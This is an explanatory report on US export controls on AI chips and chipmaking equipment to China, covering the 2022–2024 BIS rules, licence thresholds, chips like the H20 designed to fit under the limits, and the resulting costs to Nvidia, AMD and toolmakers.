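# Whom US AI chip export controls bind: foreign buyers, suppliers and domestic AI developers

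## The chip controls and three ways a rule can bind

Between October 2022 and December 2024, the US government restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI and the machines used to make them. These restrictions are export controls, which are rules about what goods, software and know-how may leave a country without official permission. The government's stated reason was national security, in particular the use of AI in weapons, intelligence work and surveillance. The companies that sell chips and machines had to comply with the controls, and buyers in China faced the resulting shortage. American AI companies continued to train and release models as before.

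### What AI developers need, and who makes it

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. To train it, a developer runs text or images through the model, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and much of it can be done in parallel. Ordinary processors are poor at parallel work, but graphics processing units (GPUs), which chip companies first built for video games, can do thousands of small calculations at once. GPUs and a few rival designs supply most of the processing power, or compute, used in AI.

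Developers train leading models on thousands of GPUs wired together. The chips must keep exchanging partial results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. Memory matters too, because a chip can't calculate while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked close beside the processor, shortens the wait. A developer who can't get the best chips can still train on a larger number of worse ones, but this takes more electricity, engineering effort and time. Losing access to a chip therefore makes compute scarcer and more expensive, but it doesn't make AI impossible.

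The company whose name is on an AI chip usually doesn't manufacture it. Nvidia, in California, designs the best-known AI chips, and AMD is an American competitor. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's chips in its factories, known as foundries or fabs. The designers use specialised software, much of it from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the memory. Toolmakers sell the machines that print, etch and inspect circuits. ASML in the Netherlands leads in lithography, which uses light to project circuit patterns onto silicon. Other toolmakers include Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan.

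*Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a primer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes most of this supply chain and the theory behind the US controls. Few companies can do each step, and many of them are in the United States or allied countries, so a Chinese customer refused at any one step will find it hard to get round the refusal. This only works if the allies cooperate. *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that as late as April 2026 members of Congress introduced a bill to tighten the equipment controls and bring allied rules into line with them, particularly those of the Netherlands and Japan. China also has its own companies at several steps, including Huawei, which designs AI chips, and the foundry SMIC.

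### The agency and its three packages

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export licence is government permission for a particular export, and where the EAR require one, exporting without it is an offence. For most sales of the newly controlled chips to China, BIS adopted a "presumption of denial", which means applicants should expect to be refused a licence. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers regard this as an effective ban.

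The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which nobody may supply specified items without a licence. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) requires a licence to export the covered chips to China or transfer them within China, whoever the buyer is. A supplier therefore needs a licence to provide those chips to an unlisted Chinese university, just as it does for Huawei. The Entity List adds a licence requirement for other goods when the customer is a listed organisation. The forum primer mistakenly describes the 2022 chip limits as limits on sales to listed organisations.

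BIS issued the controls in three main packages.

| Date | What BIS restricted |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Sales to China of high-performance AI chips and computers containing them, and of equipment and American expertise for advanced chip factories there |
| 17 October 2023 | Further chips, including models that vendors had designed to fall just under the 2022 limits; more chipmaking equipment; sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China |
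| 2 December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, 24 types of chipmaking equipment and 3 types of software; supplies to 140 organisations newly on the Entity List |

The 2023 package mostly closed gaps in the first rule. After that rule, Nvidia had brought out two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, whose links to other chips were slow enough to escape the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) announced that a different measure would replace link speed in deciding whether a chip needed a licence. The worldwide rule for companies headquartered in China closed another gap, which could have let them buy chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS also added licence requirements for exports to more than 40 additional countries where it saw a heightened risk of diversion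 to China. That figure comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS updated public information page on export controls* (2022), which the agency later extended to cover the 2023 rules.

By December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had extended its controls well up the supply chain. They now covered high-bandwidth memory, a component that *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2024) described as critical both for training AI models and for running them at scale. Most of the new tool controls applied to machines that would help China make its own chips some years later.

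In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to customers in China, on condition that a laboratory in the United States tests the chips first. The Congressional Research Service reports that some lawyers see this as a relaxation, though one with stringent criteria.

### Duty, cost and behaviour

People who argue about whom these controls "bind" often use the word in different senses. There are at least three, and a company can be bound in one sense but not in the others.

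In the narrowest sense, legal duty, a rule binds a party if the government can punish that party for breaking it. The Entity List regulation, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is addressed to the supplier: "you may not, without a license from BIS, export" the specified items to listed organisations. Being on the list is not itself an offence. The supplier need not be American, since the 2018 act also covers foreigners who pass on goods under US jurisdiction. A distributor in a third country can therefore break the rule by reselling a controlled chip to China.

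*Penalties*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists a criminal maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each export control violation. BIS can also impose administrative fines of up to $374,474 per violation (as of January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so an unlicensed sale of AI chips worth $200 million could bring a fine of $400 million. It can also deny a company its export privileges, which may be worse than any fine for a firm that depends on foreign sales. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts the case of Cadence, a design-software company that pleaded guilty in July 2025 and paid about $213 million over sales made between 2015 and 2021 to China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since 2015.

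The cost of a rule falls on whoever ends up poorer than they would have been without it. Regulations don't assign this cost, and it can fall on companies that have no duty under them. If Nvidia sells fewer GPUs, for example, the firms that make memory for those GPUs may sell less memory. A vendor barred from selling to some buyers may lose almost nothing if it has more orders than chips, because it can sell to the next customer at the same price.

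Someone is bound in behaviour if a rule stops them from doing what they would otherwise have done. This is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the rule. Legal duty is a poor guide, since a company with no thought of selling to China has the same duty as Nvidia but does nothing differently because of the rule.

A refused sale can bind different parties in different senses. Suppose that an American vendor has an order for 10,000 GPUs from a cloud company in Shanghai, which plans to train a large model on them. The vendor applies for a licence and BIS refuses. The legal duty falls on the vendor, which had to apply for the licence and faces the penalties above if it ships anyway. Both companies bear costs. The vendor loses its profit on the order, less whatever it makes by selling the chips elsewhere, and the customer has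 to pay more for each unit of compute or use less of it. The customer changes its behaviour most. It may train a smaller model, train the same model later on weaker chips, or rent capacity in a data centre abroad. An American developer training a similar model is not part of the transaction, so the refusal places no duty on it and doesn't disrupt its plans. If the refusal leaves the vendor with spare chips, the developer may get its own order sooner.

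Real cases are more complicated than this, mostly because vendors react too. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the H800. It met its legal duty and recovered some of the revenue it stood to lose, but it changed its behaviour by designing a chip it would otherwise have had little reason to make. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its language model on H800s, despite the slower links between them. Counting refused licences would overstate how tightly the 2022 rule bound Chinese developers, and counting the models they released would understate it, because that leaves out what they would have built with better chips.

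A rule can also change behaviour in ways its makers did not want. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concludes that the controls have made only limited progress towards holding back Chinese AI and high-end chips, but have clearly accelerated Beijing's effort to make its own chips.

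### Rules aimed abroad and rules for domestic developers

The people a rule binds may not be the people it is aimed at. A rule is aimed abroad if its purpose is to limit what foreigners can obtain, whoever carries the legal duty. The chip controls are clearly aimed abroad, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said from the beginning. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave the aim as restricting China's ability to buy and manufacture certain high-end chips. Two years later, BIS named two objectives, to slow China's development of advanced AI with military uses and to impair its development of its own chip industry. Nvidia and Applied Materials must obey the controls, but BIS restricts their sales to China only because of who the buyers are.

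A domestic developer rule limits, or sets conditions on, how a country's own companies train, test or release AI models. One example would be a law that barred American companies from releasing a model until it had passed a safety test. The government is concerned with what the developer does and what its model might do, so the rule would serve a purpose even if no other country had AI.

Both kinds of rule can put a legal duty on an American company, so a duty alone doesn't show which kind a rule is. Some rules have features of both. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that would have restricted Chinese access to chips and to the weights of the most advanced American models. (Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model.) The Trump administration rescinded it later that year. The rule was aimed at access abroad, but AI developers would have had to keep the weights from leaving. It would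 have limited where a company could send a model, but not how the company trained it.

These distinctions help separate two questions about the controls. The factual question is which parties the controls bound in duty, in cost and in behaviour, and whether they bound American AI developers in any of these ways. The other question is what rivalry between states can lead to. According to the race argument, a country should not restrict its own AI developers because a rival would gain the lead, and some people conclude that competition with China can produce only rules aimed abroad. The chip controls fit that conclusion, but one case does not prove it. A single rule that a government imposed on its own AI developers because of a rivalry would refute it, though it would not show that such rules are likely.

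## Who needs a licence, and when

A company selling a chip has to work out for itself whether it needs a licence, based on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. Any one of these can create a licence requirement, so a chip too weak to need a licence on its own may still need one because of who is buying it or how they will use it.

### The item

The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a numbered list of controlled goods. In October 2022 it added entry 3A090 for high-performance chips and entry 4A090 for computers and circuit boards that contain them, so a vendor couldn't avoid the control by shipping a chip inside a server. Entry 3A090 covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing power of at least 4,800, measured in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of each operation.

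Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers a chip works on. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying speed by bit length makes the speeds comparable. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. The vendor must use the top speed it claims in its brochures and the bit length that gives the highest result. It may leave out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

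Nvidia advertises 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for its A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. That gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, which was 4% over the limit. The chip's links carry 600 gigabytes per second, which was exactly the limit for link speed. The A800 has the same processor, but 3A090 did not cover it because its links run at 400 gigabytes per second.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the condition about links and rewrote the entry around two measures:

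- Total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length
- Performance density = total processing performance ÷ die area in square millimetres

Total processing performance is essentially the old score, with clearer instructions for calculating it. The new measure was density, which relates that performance to the area of the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The law firm Baker McKenzie explained the changes as a way to stop buyers from getting round the limit by using more, smaller chips. If Nvidia had split the A100 design into three equal chips, each would score only 1,664, but a buyer could combine three of them to match the performance of one A100. Each small chip would have the same density as the A100, because it would have a third of the performance on a third of the silicon. BIS could therefore control the small chips with a limit on density.

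| Entry | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a (strongest chips) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a, alternative test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b (weaker chips) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, alternative test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

After the 2023 rule, Nvidia released another chip for China, the H20. It has the same die as the company's H100, with most of the processing power turned off.

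| | A100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 312 trillion | 148 trillion |
| Die area | 826 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Total processing performance | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 |
| Performance density | 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91 |
| Link speed | 600 GB per second | 900 GB per second |
| Meets the 2022 test | Yes | No |
| Meets a 2023 test | Yes, both for 3A090.a | No |

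The H20 was far below the thresholds in 3A090.a but only just below those in 3A090.b, which a chip can meet in two ways. One requires a performance density of at least 3.2, and the H20's was 2.91. The other requires a density of at least 1.6, which the H20 had, and a total processing performance of at least 2,400, which it missed by 32. It would have been controlled if it had performed 150 trillion operations per second instead of 148. Nvidia could give it faster links than the A100's because BIS no longer counted link speed.

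BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company without changing the public rule. In April 2025 it told Nvidia directly that the H20 would need a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made some allowances in 2023. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, are outside 3A090 if their total processing performance is below 4,800. Faster gaming chips can go to China without a licence if the vendor notifies BIS beforehand and BIS raises no objection within 25 days. The same exception covers data-centre chips in 3A090.b. Nobody may use it to supply a military buyer.

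### Chips made outside the United States

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over a chip shipped from TSMC's foundry in Taiwan to Shanghai, even if the chip never enters the United States. It does so through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a product is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it is made directly from specified technology or software, or if it is made in a plant that is itself a product of such technology. A plant qualifies even if only a "major component" of it, such as an important machine, is a product of that technology. Because advanced foundries depend on American design software and machines, the rule covers nearly every leading AI chip.

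A product can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. For example, TSMC doesn't need one to send a controlled GPU to Texas. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 version of the rule for AI chips, the supplier needed a licence if the chip met the 3A090 limits and the supplier knew that the chip, or a product containing it, was going to China. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by deliberately not asking.

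A foundry may not know the performance of a chip it makes to somebody else's design. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore gave foundries a rough warning sign to look for, a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. (The A100 has about 54 billion transistors.) If a Chinese company orders such a chip, the foundry should assume it probably needs a licence unless it can establish otherwise.

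Under the 2022 rule, a Chinese company that uses American software to design an AI chip above the limits needs a US licence to send the design from China to a foundry abroad, even if its own engineers created it. If the company sends the design without a licence, the foundry is not allowed to use it either. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified this requirement by citing past cases in which chips designed by Chinese companies ended up in military use.

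### The destination

In 2022, China was the relevant destination for the new chip entries. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the whole rule to add about 1,700 licence applications a year, 1,600 of them because of the chip controls.

In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement to other countries that it associates with national security or missile concerns, or that are under a US arms embargo, except those it also lists as close partners. It kept the presumption of denial for China, Macau and the other embargoed countries. For the remaining countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, it adopted a presumption of approval, so a vendor selling to a local company there had to apply and wait but could expect to get a licence.

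### The buyer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its worldwide licence requirement for companies headquartered in China because they could otherwise have kept training AI models in data centres abroad. The requirement also applies if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, however many holding companies are in between. BIS applies a presumption of denial to these sales too, even in countries where it would normally approve a sale to a local buyer.

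Much weaker goods can need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security selected 28 listed Chinese organisations, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek and several national supercomputing centres. For these organisations, it extended the foreign direct product rule to almost any product made abroad with common American chip technology, whatever its performance. A foundry in Taiwan therefore needs a licence to make even an ordinary processor for SenseTime, though it may not need one for most other Chinese customers.

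### The use

A supplier also needs a licence if it knows that the buyer will use a product for certain purposes. One is a supercomputer in China, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defined in 2022 as a system with a peak speed of at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (roughly a room 65 feet square with a 10-foot ceiling). Chips well below the 3A090 limits count towards the total. The H20 can do about 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 4,550 of them in a room that size would reach the threshold. A supplier that knew of such a plan would have needed a licence for the H20 even when the chip did not otherwise require one.

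The other main use is the manufacture of advanced chips in China. Here the Bureau of Industry and Security looks at what the plant makes:

- processors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below, or with transistors that stand up from the silicon surface
- flash storage chips with 128 layers or more
- working-memory chips (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less

If a plant makes any of these, a supplier needs a licence to provide it with any item subject to the EAR for use in developing or producing chips, even an ordinary spare part. Applications face a presumption of denial, but if the plant belongs to a company from the United States or one of its partner countries, BIS decides case by case. A supplier therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for a South Korean company's memory plant in China than for a Chinese competitor's.

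### What "US persons" may do

A Chinese plant could still have bought a Japanese machine that the EAR didn't cover and hired American engineers to keep it running, so the Bureau of Industry and Security also restricted what "US persons" can do. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. Since October 2022, US persons have needed a licence to ship even uncontrolled goods to an advanced Chinese chip plant, help somebody else ship them, or service them there, if they know that the plant will use the goods to develop or make chips.

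The legal basis is a power that Congress gave BIS to control Americans' support for foreign weapons programmes. Before 2022 the controls generally applied only to people who knew that their work was contributing to such a programme. BIS argued that China mixes civilian and military industry so thoroughly that engineers often can't tell whether their work contributes, and it gave public notice that work for advanced chip plants could count as support. It expected its main provision on these plants to add only about five licence applications a year. Few Americans were likely to apply when there was a presumption of denial, and those doing the work could stop instead.

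The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought the restriction into effect on 12 October 2022, five days after the equipment controls. In 2023 BIS defended this speed against industry complaints, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and acquire key tools. It also narrowed the restriction to people who authorise a shipment, deliver the goods or service them, and exempted clerical work.

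### Memory and machines in December 2024

The next set of rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), added a test for high-bandwidth memory. A memory stack needs a licence for China if its speed in gigabytes per second, divided by its area in square millimetres, is more than 2. An HBM3 stack, a type common in AI chips at the time, is far above this limit, moving about 819 gigabytes per second over little more than 100 square millimetres. The test applies to memory sold separately. If the memory is already in the same package as a processor, BIS applies the processor limits to the whole product, so the H20 could keep its high-bandwidth memory without coming under the new control.

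The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wrote new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking machines, to impair the production of advanced chips in places and by companies that concerned it. These went further than the rule for AI chips, because they could cover a machine built abroad if it contained a chip made with American technology, as almost every modern machine does. BIS exempted shipments from Japan, the Netherlands and a number of other countries, leaving control of their toolmakers' sales largely to their own governments.

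The same package covered software keys, the codes that unlock a program or renew the right to use it. BIS made clear that a supplier needs a licence for the key wherever it would need one for the software. A design-software company therefore can't email a restricted Chinese customer a new code for a program it already has without a licence.

### One chip, three buyers

Suppose that in December 2024 a vendor in California has three orders for 1,000 A100s each. One is from an AI lab across town, one from a lab in Beijing, and one from a Singapore company whose parent is in Beijing. None of the buyers is on the Entity List.

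Nobody has to apply for a licence for the California sale, because the chips aren't leaving the country. The vendor needn't tell BIS about it, and neither company faces punishment unless it knows that the chips are on their way to somebody who may not have them. The lab can use the chips to train a model of any size, for any customer, and can publish the weights. If it later sells its old A100s to Beijing, it becomes an exporter and needs a licence like any other supplier. (Controlled technical information raises a separate question, since sharing it with a foreign employee can count as a "deemed export", but BIS excluded deemed exports from its chip control.)

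The vendor must apply for a licence to fill the Beijing order and should expect a refusal, which would leave the lab without the chips but not in breach of any law. If the vendor ships them anyway, it faces punishment, as does any freight company that knowingly helps. The lab can also break the law, because the EAR forbid anyone to buy or use goods they know were exported illegally, or to lie to obtain a licence. But American prosecutors can't easily reach a lab in Beijing, so the US government is more likely to put it on the Entity List, which also deters its other suppliers.

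BIS could also grant the licence, and has been more willing to do so for some chips since December 2025. It can attach conditions, such as requiring that the chips stay at a named site or that the lab not resell them. The vendor has to pass the conditions on in writing to anyone they affect. Even without a special condition, the lab needs another licence to hand the chips to a different company in China.

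Singapore is one of the partner countries, and the vendor could sell the same chips to a local bank there without a licence under these rules. It needs one for this buyer because the parent is in Beijing, and BIS will presume that it should refuse the application. Selling through a Singapore distributor doesn't avoid the requirement. If the distributor knows who owns the customer, it must apply for a licence before handing over the chips, even though they never leave Singapore. The United States can punish it if it doesn't. If the subsidiary gets the chips under a licence, it must follow any conditions and would need further permission to send them to its parent.

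In each of these cases, whoever is about to hand over the chips must apply for the licence. This is usually a vendor, foundry or distributor. The law mostly affects Chinese buyers when BIS refuses their suppliers a licence or adds the buyers to the Entity List, but buyers take on duties of their own once they have chips to pass on. The main exceptions are Chinese chip designers who need a licence to send a file abroad and buyers who knowingly take part in an illegal sale.

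These rules impose no duties on the California lab in how it trains or releases a model. The closest the Bureau of Industry and Security came to that subject in 2023 was to request comments on what rules might be needed for cloud companies whose customers develop large AI models with both civilian and military uses. It also asked how a cloud company would recognise such a customer. It did not ask whether American developers should test models before releasing them.

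## Costs to chip vendors and toolmakers

A vendor's loss from a refused licence depends mostly on whether it can sell the chips to someone else. Nvidia had plenty of other buyers for its standard chips but almost none for those it had designed for China.

### Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia reported $7.1 billion of revenue from China in the financial year to January 2022. This fell to $5.8 billion the next year, which included the first chip rule and a slump in gaming sales, then rose to $10.3 billion the year after. Nvidia used to classify revenue by shipping destination but now uses the location of its direct customer's headquarters, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). edgar.tools' *Segment Information* reproduces the figures on the new basis from Nvidia's annual report.

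| Financial year ending | Revenue from China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

These figures include Hong Kong and cover all of Nvidia's products, not just AI chips. They are only a rough guide to who ends up with the chips, because a sale to a Taiwanese server maker counts as Taiwan revenue even if the servers go to Shanghai. Still, Nvidia's China revenue doubled in the year after the October 2023 rule, when it was selling the H20.

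On 9 April 2025, Nvidia learned that it would need a licence to export the H20, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supplies it had already committed to buy (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip* reports that revenue from China then fell from $5.5 billion to $2.8 billion in one quarter. By the quarter ending in October 2025, data-centre chip sales to China were essentially nil, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025).

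Three months after stopping H20 sales, the Trump administration agreed to let them resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. But in August Chinese regulators told state-backed buyers to avoid the chip, and many cancelled their contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The write-down followed directly from the US decision to stop sales, but Chinese regulators were partly responsible for the missing sales later in the year.

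AMD took a charge of about $800 million when the MI308, its own chip for China, came under the same requirement. AMD's China revenue fell from $5.2 billion in 2022 to $3.4 billion in 2023, then rose to $6.2 billion in 2024, but those totals are a poor measure of the controls' effect because they include ordinary processors for PCs and servers. Even a licence doesn't guarantee revenue. Mathur, in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, reports that congressional records still listed approved AMD orders as "not shipped".

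### How much Nvidia lost overall

Nvidia's revenue outside China grew by 86% in the year to January 2026. At the same growth rate, its China revenue would have reached about $47 billion, $27 billion more than the actual figure. The top revenue goal in Nvidia's executive bonus scheme fell by a similar amount after the H20 decision, dropping automatically from $190 billion to $160 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA reports $215.9 billion in FY 2026 revenue*.

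Both figures probably overstate the loss, because Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia had cut production of the H200, the chip it was about to be allowed to sell to China, to fill more profitable orders from US cloud companies and allied governments. Nvidia's total revenue for the year was well above even the original bonus goal.

In November 2026, the US government barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that this might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the ban would not affect total revenue because the company had a backlog of orders, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress had an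 obvious interest in reassuring investors, but the company's recent results support her claim. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 103% in a year. Licensed sales to China contributed $2.4 billion of that.

### Chips designed to fit under the limits

Nvidia responded to each rule with a chip just below its limits, and BIS or the White House then restricted that chip too. BIS restricted the A800 and H800 in 2023 and the H20 in April 2025.

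Nvidia next tried the B30A, a cut-down version of its newer Blackwell design. The Decoder reports that Nvidia had already sent samples to Chinese customers when the White House blocked the chip in late 2025. The administration had earlier hinted that it might accept a Blackwell chip 30–50% weaker than the original. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that the B30A would still have been more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip.

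Redesigning a chip takes engineering time, but the larger risk is being left with stock that few customers outside China want. Nvidia kept its Chinese revenue for longer by making special chips, but was left with unwanted H20 stock when the rules changed.

*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that the government was punishing companies for complying, because it changed the rules after they had designed products to meet them. The complaint is fair about planning, since a company can't invest sensibly when a limit may change after it has placed its orders. But the government wanted to limit what Chinese developers could do with the chips. A chip that met the letter of the rule but was still good for training large models defeated that purpose, and Nvidia had reason to expect a response after 2023.

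In December 2025 the government eased the controls by agreeing to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older chip that had not been weakened for export. Tom's Hardware puts its performance at roughly six times the H20's. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the change could shrink the performance gap created by the controls from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Once Nvidia could sell the H200, it had little reason to make another weakened chip.

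### Toolmakers

In late 2022, the toolmaker Applied Materials warned that the new rules could cost it up to $2.5 billion in the following financial year, and Lam Research, another toolmaker, gave a similar figure. But China's share of their revenue soon rose well above its level before the controls, according to their annual reports.

| China's share of revenue | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
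| Applied Materials | 28% | 27% | 37% |
| Lam Research | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| KLA | 29% | 27% | 43% |
| ASML | 14% | 26% | 36% |

(These are financial years, which end in June for Lam and KLA, October for Applied Materials and December for ASML.)

The controls covered machines for advanced chips, and Chinese companies were building many plants for older chips, such as those used in cars and appliances. They also had reason to buy early in case the rules tightened. Part of the rise in China's share of revenue reflects weak demand elsewhere, but sales to China also rose in dollars. Applied Materials' China revenue rose from $7.2 billion in 2023 to $10.1 billion in 2024. China's share of the three American companies' revenue fell back to roughly a third in 2025.

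Toolmakers' sales to China grew even though the controls placed a serious legal duty on them. The controls may still have cost them revenue, because Chinese customers would presumably have bought advanced machines too.

ASML gained because, as a Dutch company, it was largely subject to Dutch policy, and the Netherlands restricted exports later than the United States did. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses ASML as an example of how Chinese companies got round American restrictions. They bought more from ASML until the Dutch government, under US pressure, limited its exports. American toolmakers therefore had a commercial interest in allies adopting the same rules.

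### Lost market value

In a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani and colleagues measured what happens to American suppliers when BIS puts one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list. They collected the additions to these lists by hand and matched them with data on who supplies whom. Their share-price sample covers 250 events between 2010 and 2022, affecting 156 suppliers.

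Crosignani and colleagues used an event study, which compares a share's actual return around an announcement with the return a statistical model predicts from the wider market. If a share falls by 4% when the model predicts a fall of 1.5%, the "abnormal" return is −2.5%. They added up these differences from ten days before each announcement to 20 days after. They found nothing unusual beforehand, then an average abnormal fall of 2.5%. This came to $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all suppliers combined.

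That total is the fall in investors' valuations of the companies over more than a decade of listings, not a yearly loss of revenue, and investors can be wrong. But the researchers also found that revenue, profits and employment fell at these suppliers compared with similar firms that exported to China, and that banks tightened lending to these suppliers. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not replace their lost Chinese customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

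Suppliers also pulled back further than the law required. After a listing, they ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, and formed 60–68% fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers worried these customers might pass goods on to a listed company or be listed next themselves.

The study covers much more than the AI chip rules. The events it examines are additions to the Entity List and two other BIS lists, one for military buyers and one for organisations BIS can't verify. Many of the suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery. The study does not estimate the effect of the chip thresholds that apply to all of China. Its results are also a poor guide to the effect on Nvidia, which had other customers waiting to buy. The $130 billion figure is better evidence of what happens to suppliers without such a queue.

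Some of the loss falls on people outside the industry. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that mutual funds holding the affected suppliers' shares had lower returns and higher volatility.

### Fines and payments to the government

The largest fines have mostly concerned sales to organisations on the Entity List, as the Cadence case did. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for supplying Huawei without a licence. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over machines that reached SMIC through South Korea. That was twice the value of the shipments but only about 1% of the company's annual revenue. For AI chips, Tom's Hardware reports that the Justice Department has charged several people with smuggling Nvidia products to China.

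Since 2025 the government has also sought money from legal sales. It first proposed that Nvidia and AMD pay it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, though The Decoder reported in November 2025 that the arrangement was not yet final. A 25% charge on the H200 followed. The chips are made in Taiwan, and under the new terms they must go through the United States for testing before reaching China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the charge as a tariff on that import, while Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* calls it a cut of revenue. The distinction matters because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

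The full 25% on all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 would be $600 million. The amount may be lower because customs value can differ from the sale price and the $2.4 billion may include other chips from the same family. The licence terms also cap sales volume. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that a vendor may ship to China no more than half the quantity it ships to American customers.

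The US government takes a quarter of the proceeds from H200 sales to China, which gives it a financial reason to approve sales it once considered dangerous. It has had little to collect so far. Beijing restricted H200 imports, and AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026. Nvidia announced that month that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

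### The vendors' case against the controls

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that keeping American vendors out of China gives the market to Chinese competitors. Huawei gets revenue that would have gone to Nvidia and can spend it on developing better chips. ITIF adds that American companies need foreign sales to fund their research because the US market alone is too small. It cites analysts who expected Huawei's Ascend 910C to match Nvidia's H100 at 60–70% of the cost.

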